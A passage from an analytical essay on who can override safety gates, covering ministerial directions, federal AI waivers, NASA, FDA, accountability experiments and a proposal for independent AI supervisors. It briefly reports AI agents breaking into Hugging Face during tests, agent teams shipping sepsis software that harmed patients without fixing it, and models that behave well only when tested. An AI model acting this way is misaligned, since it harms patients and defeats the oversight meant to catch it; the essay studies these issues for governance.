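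Ministers usually issue two or three directions a year, mostly about value for money, according to Prospect, which counted 89 since 1990. The official list shows none between 2011 and 2014. Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* (2021) reported seven in 2018, five in 2019 and 19 in 2020. Most of the 2020 directions concerned emergency support for businesses. Officials could not show that hurried loans were good value, and ministers decided that speed mattered more. This is a sensible use of an override, because the officials applied their normal standards honestly and an elected politician openly decided to depart from them.

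### Whether the letter deters anyone

Durrant (2021) wrote that ministers normally choose another option when officials warn them that a policy may be poor value or hard to carry out. If so, the rule has most of its effect before anybody writes a letter. But as Prospect pointed out, nobody knows how many directions officials have avoided through persuasion. A low number of directions could also mean that officials rarely dare to ask for one.

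Northern Ireland gives some reason for doubt. Its ministers issued 36 directions before the pandemic and England's issued 56, according to agendaNi's *Ministerial directions*, although England has nearly thirty times as many people. The two sets of rules are similar, so the difference probably comes from politics. Northern Irish ministers also issued more directions from 2020 onwards, even though their government began publishing each one in April 2021. The pandemic and a missing budget explain part of the increase, but publishing the directions didn't prevent it.

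In the best-known British cases, ministers overruled good advice in writing. In 1991 Tim Lankester, the senior official for overseas aid, objected to spending £234 million on the Pergau dam in Malaysia. The foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, ordered him to proceed. In 1994 the High Court ruled the aid unlawful, and Hurd kept his job. Until December 1994, departments did not have to tell the Treasury about ministerial directions that concerned only value for money, according to Hansard (1999). In 2015 Richard Heaton, the top official at the Cabinet Office, objected to a £3 million grant to the charity Kids Company. Two ministers ordered him to pay it, and the charity closed within weeks.

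Prospect warned that asking for a direction may limit an official's career, while ministers rarely seem to suffer even when they turn out to be wrong. Lankester and Heaton each went on to run another department, so asking did not end either man's career. But these are famous cases, and there is no record of officials whom ministers quietly pass over for promotion.

### Waivers for government AI

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) adapted the idea for AI in memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its effects, and someone who did not help develop the system must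 review the assessment. The agency must also monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight and let people appeal. If a system does not comply, the agency must stop using it.

Each agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of these practices for a particular system. The officer must first assess the system's risks and conclude in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Officers cannot delegate this decision to anyone below them. They must renew each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, with the justification and evidence.

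The agency must also publish a summary of each waiver. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) set April 3, 2026 as the deadline for the first summaries. An agency that keeps a system off its public list must still publish how many requirements it has waived for that system.

These are good rules for keeping records, but they let the chief AI officer waive a safeguard without anyone else's consent. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates". The person whose job is to get the agency using more AI therefore also decides when to waive the safeguards, much as the manager of the shuttle's boosters could waive the constraint on their O-rings. Some agencies have stricter rules. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

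Few waivers are publicly known. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, based on questions to 28 agencies in April 2026, describes only one. The Department of Energy had waived the independent review of a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it had also classed the tool as not high-impact, which meant it needed no waiver. The true number of waivers may be higher, because several large departments, including Homeland Security and Justice, had not yet published updated lists.

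The low number may reflect restraint, but an official who wants to avoid a safeguard will also rarely need to sign a waiver. The agency can instead decide that a system is not high-impact after all, which exempts it from every minimum practice. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with a records system, and the Department of Energy did it with two Microsoft office assistants. Those decisions may well be right, since office software seldom determines anybody's rights. If a system belongs to a category that OMB presumes to be high-impact, an official must explain the exemption in writing, and the agency must normally publish a summary with the justification. Small, short pilot projects are also exempt once the chief AI officer certifies them.

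M-25-21 replaced a Biden administration memorandum, as the Federation of American Scientists (2026) noted, and agencies were working to M-25-21's deadlines in April 2026. It does not cover national security systems. For weapons, Vought referred agencies to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which the department last rewrote in January 2023.

### Autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the armed forces use it, unless it is exempt, as certain defences against incoming missiles are. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but cannot waive the separate legal review.

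This rule is thus stronger than M-25-21, because the power to waive belongs to somebody well above the programme seeking the weapon. It is weaker on openness, because the directive does not require the Pentagon to publish waivers. Congress passed a law in December 2024 requiring periodic reports on approvals and waivers, so some legislators should learn of them, but the public has no reliable count. Secrecy about new weapons is often justified, but it means that only people inside the government can read a waiver.

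### What makes a written override costly

An official has little to fear from signing an override if the people who read it cannot or will not act on it. Califf read the objections to Woodcock's decision and deferred to her. OMB reads the AI waivers, but it is also pressing agencies to adopt AI faster. The British arrangement is somewhat better because the auditors and legislators who read a minister's direction do not work for the minister and can question him or her in public. They usually can't undo the decision, though, and Hurd's career suggests that embarrassment alone is a mild penalty.

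Timing also matters, especially if the harm is irreversible. A British minister must sign before the official spends the money, so someone has at least a moment to object. The FDA published Marks's first memo promptly, but it had already approved Elevidys. An American agency can start using an AI system and tell OMB about the waiver up to 30 days later. If an AI company released a dangerous model under such a rule, criminals could use it for a month before anyone outside the company read the reasons.

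The rules also differ in how they treat the person who objects. A British accounting officer's refusal stops the spending until the minister orders it, and the officer escapes blame for what follows. Unger had to appeal a decision his superior had already made, while members of the public sent his colleagues abusive letters. Under M-25-21, nobody has to object before an officer grants a waiver, and the Los Alamos waiver removed the independent reviewer who might have objected.

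AI developers could adopt the British rule with little effort. OpenAI does not require a leader who rejects its advisory group's recommendation to record why, and Anthropic's two executives normally tell the board only after they have decided. Under a version of the British rule, the hypothetical chief executive would have to send her head of safety a written order to release the model despite the failed test, with copies to the board and an outside regulator. If she were ignoring the test to meet the launch date, she might hesitate to put that on paper. But if she sincerely believed that the test exaggerated the danger, she would probably write a long, well-argued memo, as Woodcock and Marks did, and release the model.

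## What the cases share and where they differ

Woodcock and Marks were accountable by name for overruling their reviewers, and most of the leaders in the earlier cases were just as easy to identify. The outcomes ranged from decades without a reactor accident in one case to the deaths of everyone on board in another.

| Case | Who was accountable | What they could lose | Gate | Who could override it | Protection for objectors | What followed |
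|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hacking tests, 2026 | Leaders whom OpenAI has not named | Nothing that OpenAI has disclosed | None; on-call staff could only advise | Nobody needed to | No known objector | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's releases, 2026 | Altman or his designee | Job and reputation | Safety and Security Committee | Altman can overrule the advisory group but not the committee | Weak; leaders appoint the advisory group | Released GPT-6 Astra, withheld GPT-6.1 Astra |
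| Anthropic's Risk Reports, 2026 | Amodei and McCandlish | Jobs, reputations, large shareholdings | Their own two sign-offs; board and trust approval if the case rests on competitors | Usually nobody else has to agree | Partial; the board receives staff criticisms | Acknowledged meeting the research threshold in November |
| TSB migration, 2018 | Abarca | Career, and a fine he had to pay himself | Board approval | The board | Not put to the test | Disruption for 1.9 million customers |
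| Challenger, 1986 | Mulloy at NASA, Kilminster at Thiokol | Careers | Launch constraint; contractor's consent | Mulloy; Thiokol's managers | None; Thiokol sidelined McDonald | Seven deaths |
| Titan, 2023 | Rush | His life and his company | None that bound him | Rush | None; OceanGate fired Lochridge and Nissen | Five deaths |
| US nuclear navy, since 1963 | Director, captains, warranted engineers | Careers | Reactor rules; SUBSAFE certification | Technical experts who do not answer for the schedule | Strong; separate chain of command | No reactor accident, no certified submarine lost |
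| FDA's Duchenne drugs, 2016–2024 | Woodcock, then Marks | Reputation | Reviewers' recommendation | The centre's director | Partial; a right of appeal | Eteplirsen still unconfirmed, Elevidys restricted after deaths |
| British spending orders | The minister | Reputation, rarely office | Accounting officer's refusal | The minister, in writing | Strong; the minister takes the blame | Mostly unremarkable, with some notorious failures |

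The table gives little evidence that leaders decide better when they have more to lose. Rush had the most to lose, and the Navy's directors had comparatively little. The outcomes correspond more closely to who could override the gate. At NASA, OceanGate and the FDA, people who favoured going ahead had the power to set the objection aside, and they did. The Navy gives that power to experts who are not responsible for the schedule.

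The cases of TSB and British accounting officers complicate this. Nobody overrode TSB's board. It approved the migration because its information was bad, so people who approve decisions need sound evidence as well as the power to refuse. British accounting officers have better protection than most objectors, but ministers can still order them to go ahead with spending they object to, so protecting the objector does not by itself stop the decision.

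### Disasters leave better records

These cases are not a fair sample, because investigators examine disasters like Titan, while a launch that a nervous manager quietly postponed leaves no public record. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is unusual in being public.

Looking only at disasters can lead to the wrong conclusion about accountability. Suppose that 90% of organisations name someone responsible for each major risk, and that naming makes no difference to safety. About 90% of disasters will then happen in organisations that named someone, and a reader of inquiry reports might decide that accountability is useless or even dangerous. Evidence about procedural gates has the same problem. Inquiries usually find a rule that somebody bypassed, but organisations that never had a disaster may bypass rules just as often.

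In the Navy's case the bias runs towards success, and the FDA cases attracted attention precisely because the directors disagreed with their staff.

The cases therefore cannot show how often accountability helps. To measure that, researchers must compare accountable people with similar people who are not accountable. Psychologists have done this by randomly assigning some people to explain themselves.

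### When expecting to explain helps

In a typical accountability experiment, researchers tell some participants that they will have to justify their judgements to somebody, and tell the rest that they won't. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and concluded that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. It is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thought under fairly narrow conditions. Before forming an opinion, people must learn that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they do not know. That audience should be well informed and interested in both accuracy and how people reach their judgements, and it should have a legitimate reason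 to ask. Tetlock later said in an interview with Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

One experiment shows why the conditions matter. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, varied whether people knew their audience's views and whether they had already committed themselves to a position. Those who had not committed themselves shifted towards the audience's views if they knew them, and otherwise thought more flexibly and anticipated objections. Those who had committed themselves spent most of their effort defending their position, which psychologists call bolstering.

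The hypothetical chief executive who takes responsibility for releasing her model doesn't meet most of these conditions. She has already decided, and she probably knows that her investors want the launch. The experiments suggest that she will put her effort into arguing that the test was wrong. An obligation to explain herself to a sceptical outside expert before she had seen the result would probably do more good.

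Threats can make bolstering worse. Tetlock and colleagues describe a role-playing experiment by Fox and Staw in which participants playing managers with insecure jobs and a sceptical board put more money into a failing policy. This casts doubt on the premise that having something to lose makes a leader careful, because a leader who fears for her job may find it safer to press on than to admit a mistake.

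Accountability can also distort how people use evidence. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, found that accountable people gave more weight to irrelevant information when making predictions. This is one reason to doubt that a 972-page memorandum helped TSB's directors. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising agency staff, found that accountability could push managers towards information acceptable to the people they answered to, even when it was not the most accurate. Accountability also made them more confident, whether or not their predictions were right.

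Most of these studies used short tasks with low stakes, and experimenters cannot threaten participants with prison or ask them to approve a dangerous machine. But there is no obvious reason people would be less defensive when their careers depend on having been right.

### Answering for the method or for the result

A person can be held accountable for how they made a decision, as Abarca mainly was, or for its outcome. A company holds its chief executive accountable for the outcome when it dismisses her after a disaster without asking whether she could have foreseen it.

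Early experiments supported holding people accountable for their method rather than for results alone. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) asked people to judge other people's attitudes. Those who expected to explain their method gave better-calibrated probabilities, meaning that what they called 70% likely was true closer to 70% of the time. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates likened accountability for results alone to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, because it adds pressure without guidance.

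Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, doubted that such findings would carry over to real organisations. Experimenters usually did not tell people what a good method was, so participants had to think hard about what they could defend. Employees normally know which procedures their superiors approve of and can follow them without thinking. The experiments may also have treated the two groups differently in other ways. People who answered for their method often expected an interview with someone interested in their reasoning, while those who answered for their results often just received a bonus for correct answers. And in at least one experiment, reported in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, the benefit did not appear.

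A much longer experiment favoured holding people accountable for results. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, studied 1,850 people in a ten-month forecasting tournament with 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They trained everyone in the same forecasting methods, then randomly assigned people to be held accountable for their accuracy, their method, or both equally.

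They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and always answering 50% on yes-or-no questions earns 0.5. The averaged forecasts of each group scored as follows:

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score | Equivalent to always giving the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 63% |
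| Accuracy and method | 0.297 | 61% |
| Method | 0.330 | 59% |

The gap between the first and last groups grew during the tournament. Forecasters who said they used the recommended methods were more accurate in every group, so the methods were sound. But half of the method score came from habits the researchers could count, such as how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they included. Grading people on such habits evidently improved their accuracy less than grading them on accuracy itself. AI companies that measure their safety work by completed steps may find the same.

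One clear advantage of making forecasters answer for their method was that their explanations influenced other forecasters more often. Those who read one changed their own forecast 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for explanations from the group that answered only for accuracy. About 85% of all such changes were improvements. A company that wants its staff to learn from a leader's reasoning should therefore require her to explain it.

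Chang and colleagues also compared forecasters held accountable for accuracy with a group not held accountable for anything, and the gap was larger, 0.282 against 0.411. This is weaker evidence because the groups were not well matched and the second group also received no feedback, without which people have little chance to improve, whether or not they are accountable.

The tournament relied on feedback, which makes it a poor model for decisions about catastrophic risk. A forecaster learned the answer to about three questions a month, but a careless chief executive may never learn of her mistake, because the catastrophe she risked may not happen. A board would therefore have to judge her mainly by how she makes decisions, against standards she did not write.

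### Accountable people and a risky drug

Accountability makes people more cautious in some settings. Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, asked people whether a drug with dangerous side effects was acceptable. They varied the risks, the benefits, whether the drug was already on sale, and whether participants felt accountable. Participants who felt accountable were especially reluctant to accept the risk of a drug that was not yet on the market. When the risk was moderate or high, they were also more likely to delay the decision or pass it to somebody else, even though the drug would save many more people than it would kill.

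This supports the hope that accountable leaders will hesitate to release a dangerous model. It also supports Woodcock's complaint that officials worry too little about refusing a good drug. But people accepted the same risk more readily from a drug already on sale, so their caution was about change rather than danger itself. An AI company that releases a model every month, or has a test already running, may regard continuing as normal. Accountability could then make its leaders reluctant to stop, which is one reason OpenAI's new default of pausing a test after a serious alert is valuable.

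### A safety lead among AI agents

An experiment with AI agents in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to support naming a responsible person. The experiment compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model and given the same job. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but doing both was impossible.

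Teams mostly sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software detected sepsis at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, and less likely to fix it when they noticed that it would harm patients. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

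The researchers then tried several remedies. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety or requiring programmers to refer their concerns to the manager for a decision. Appointing one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, helped with three of the five models but had uneven results with the other two. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification was the most reliable remedy, but it only partly closed the gap for one model on a second task, building a news recommender.

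The result is only weak evidence about executives. An agent has no career, fortune or freedom to lose, so the experiment could not test whether the threat of consequences makes a leader careful. The safety lead also had no launch date to meet and no shares in the company. Its role was closer to that of a head of safety who can fix the product than to that of a chief executive who offers to take the blame. All five models were versions of Anthropic's Claude, and agents built on other models may behave differently.

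The remedy most like the executive's offer, having programmers refer their concerns to the manager, did not close the gap. The remedy that worked gave someone both the job of finding problems and the authority to fix them, along with a written standard.

### The surgical checklist

Experience with surgical checklists suggests that a procedure can also fail when nobody takes responsibility for it. In 2008 the World Health Organization published a checklist for surgical teams to go through aloud before, during and after an operation, to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the incision site. Its manual makes one person, often a nurse, responsible for running the checklist and holding up the operation until the team has dealt with each item.

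In the first trial, published in 2009, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist, according to *Utilization of surgical safety checklists by urological surgeons in Germany*. Ontario then required its hospitals to report whether they used a checklist. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a 2014 study by Urbach and colleagues that compared 109,341 patients before the hospitals adopted one with 106,360 afterwards. Mortality fell by only 8.5%, which could have been chance, according to *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital*. A study this large would almost certainly have detected a halving of deaths.

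Teams in the trial hospitals may have taken responsibility for the checklist, while many in Ontario may have just completed a form that somebody else required. Studies of actual use give this some support. At the teaching hospital, use of a checklist for heart surgery was associated with 62% lower mortality. A survey of 172 Ethiopian health facilities, *Compliance with the World Health Organization’s surgical safety checklist and related postoperative outcomes*, also found lower mortality where staff used a checklist.

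But none of these studies shows that a lack of ownership explains Ontario's result. Surgical teams may skip a checklist in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway, which would make the checklist look better than it is. Ontario's hospitals may also have had less to gain because they were already fairly safe, and the first trial had no comparison group. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 25 studies, found mixed results elsewhere. Still, requiring a procedure did not guarantee its benefits. An AI company could likewise adopt another developer's safety framework word for word and gain little from it.

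### What a gate adds to a leader

An invented example shows how much is at stake in the choice between a leader, a gate and both. Suppose that a leader, judging alone, would wrongly approve 20% of the dangerous systems that reach her. A gate, such as a test run by outside engineers, would miss 30% of them. If a release needs both approvals and their mistakes are independent, only 6% of dangerous systems get through:

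0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06

Now suppose she can override the gate. Out of every 100 dangerous systems, she wants to release 20. The gate lets 6 pass and refuses 14. If she overrides 80% of those refusals, another 11.2 get through, for a total of 17.2, compared with 20 if there were no gate. The company is barely safer than it would be without the gate, even though it still tests every system.

To replace the gate, accountability would have to cut the leader's own error rate from 20% to 6%, a 70% reduction. The experiments give little reason to expect that much improvement. In the forecasting tournament comparison most favorable to accountability, people held accountable for their accuracy had Brier scores only about 31% lower than people who were not accountable for anything. A Brier score is not an error rate, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable.

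She could get to 6% by refusing more systems, including safe ones. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, point out that accountability may change which mistakes people make without making them better at telling cases apart. Suppose the warning signs she sees follow a bell curve, and dangerous systems score on average two standard deviations higher than safe ones. If she approves 20% of dangerous systems, she refuses about 12% of safe ones. If she becomes strict enough to approve only 6% of dangerous systems, she refuses about 33% of safe ones. Suppose instead that she keeps her original standard and adds a gate that is as good as she is at telling the two apart and misses 30% of dangerous systems. Together they also approve 6% of dangerous systems, but they refuse only about 18% of safe ones. Adding the gate leads to fewer refusals of safe systems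 because it brings new evidence, whereas fear only makes her stricter with the evidence she has.

The same arithmetic can test the claim that taking responsibility works as a licence. Suppose the leader normally overrides 10% of refusals, so that 7.4% of dangerous systems get through. She then announces that she will answer personally for every release. This makes her more careful, and her own error rate falls from 20% to 15%. But she also feels entitled to overrule the gate, and now overrides 80% of refusals. The share of dangerous systems that get through rises to 12.9%.

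Defenders of personal accountability may fairly object that gates can also make leaders lazy. If the leader assumes that the engineers will catch any problem, her error rate might double to 40%, and 12% of dangerous systems would be approved even with a binding gate. That is twice as many as if she had stayed careful, but still fewer than the 20% she would approve without the gate. Her error rate would have to reach 67% before the gate no longer reduced the number of dangerous systems approved.

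Correlated errors are a greater danger. The 6% figure assumes that the gate is no more likely to miss a system that fools the leader than any other dangerous system. Suppose instead that one dangerous system in ten behaves well whenever anybody tests it, and so fools both. If the overall error rates stay at 20% and 30% and the remaining mistakes are independent, these systems account for 10% of dangerous systems getting through, and the other mistakes coincide for another 2.2%. The total is 12.2%, about twice the original figure. In the extreme case, the gate misses every dangerous system that the leader would wrongly approve, and all 20% get through.

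Real reviewers often share blind spots. TSB's directors and Abarca relied on the same assurance from the supplier, and Anthropic's two executives read the same Risk Report. A second approval based on the same evidence adds much less than the multiplication suggests. A gate adds most when its staff collect their own evidence by a different method and don't know what the leader hopes to find.

### A proposal: *Who Can Say No?*

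A paper from October 2026 proposes combining a named decision-maker with an outside power to stop. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it while that still matters, and to be accountable if they fail to. They propose three measures:

- **A decision owner.** One named person owns each important decision, and the company makes a record before acting on it. The record contains the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. The objectors' names stay confidential. The rule also applies to standing instructions to AI agents, each of which needs an owner and an expiry date.
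- **A supervisor.** An independent team works inside the company with the power to halt certain steps, such as a very large training run or a release. All participating companies pay into a common fund, so none of them pays its own supervisor. The person who can order a stop does not report to the chief executive.
- **Two clocks.** For each new generation of models, the company publishes how long it took to build and how long an independent team took to check. It also commits in advance to what must be finished before the next step.

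The record would fit the experiments well, because it makes people account for a decision before they make it and lets others judge their method rather than the result. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that judging results alone rewards the surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. The supervisor would have the power to stop things, which the six METR evaluators at Anthropic lack. The clocks address delays like OpenAI's in understanding its early warnings in 2026.

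Rosenbacke and colleagues think lasting supervision will need a law, because a contract binds only companies that sign it, and a company could withdraw when a stop became expensive. They also acknowledge that the supervisor would depend on the company for access and perhaps for expertise, that companies would try to manipulate the clocks, and that a long check can still be a poor one. They add that a named person cannot stop a system that acts faster than people can respond. Three of the four researchers disclose that they work on tools for reviewing such decisions.

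The paper's fifty older safeguards, from football referees to bank supervisors, are weak support for the proposal. The examples were chosen to illustrate its principles, and the paper acknowledges that the list is not evidence that these arrangements would work for AI. Famous institutions are also mostly ones that survived, so the list has the same selection problem as the Navy's record.

The order of the steps is a more serious difficulty. For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies only to publish who decides, what they decided, the two clocks and the rule for the next step, because a company can do this alone without slowing down. The power to stop comes only with the later contract, so at first the company would have an identified owner but no new gate. They accept that such a record provides only answerability. Anthropic has already identified its two decision-makers, but this did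 not give anyone outside the company the power to refuse.

They reply that many lasting safeguards began as one small rule, and that a published refusal to answer would embarrass a company in front of customers and investors. They also hope that hospitals and banks will prefer suppliers whose decisions they can defend. Such pressure may work for ordinary failures, which customers notice and are harmed by, but it is less likely to work for a catastrophe that mostly harms people who never bought the product.

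The supervisor could also make mistakes, and stopping a safe and useful system would do harm. Rosenbacke and colleagues would limit these risks with short emergency stops, a fast appeal and a published reason for every override. Whoever hears the appeal would hold the final power to override, and would need to be as independent of the launch date as the supervisor.
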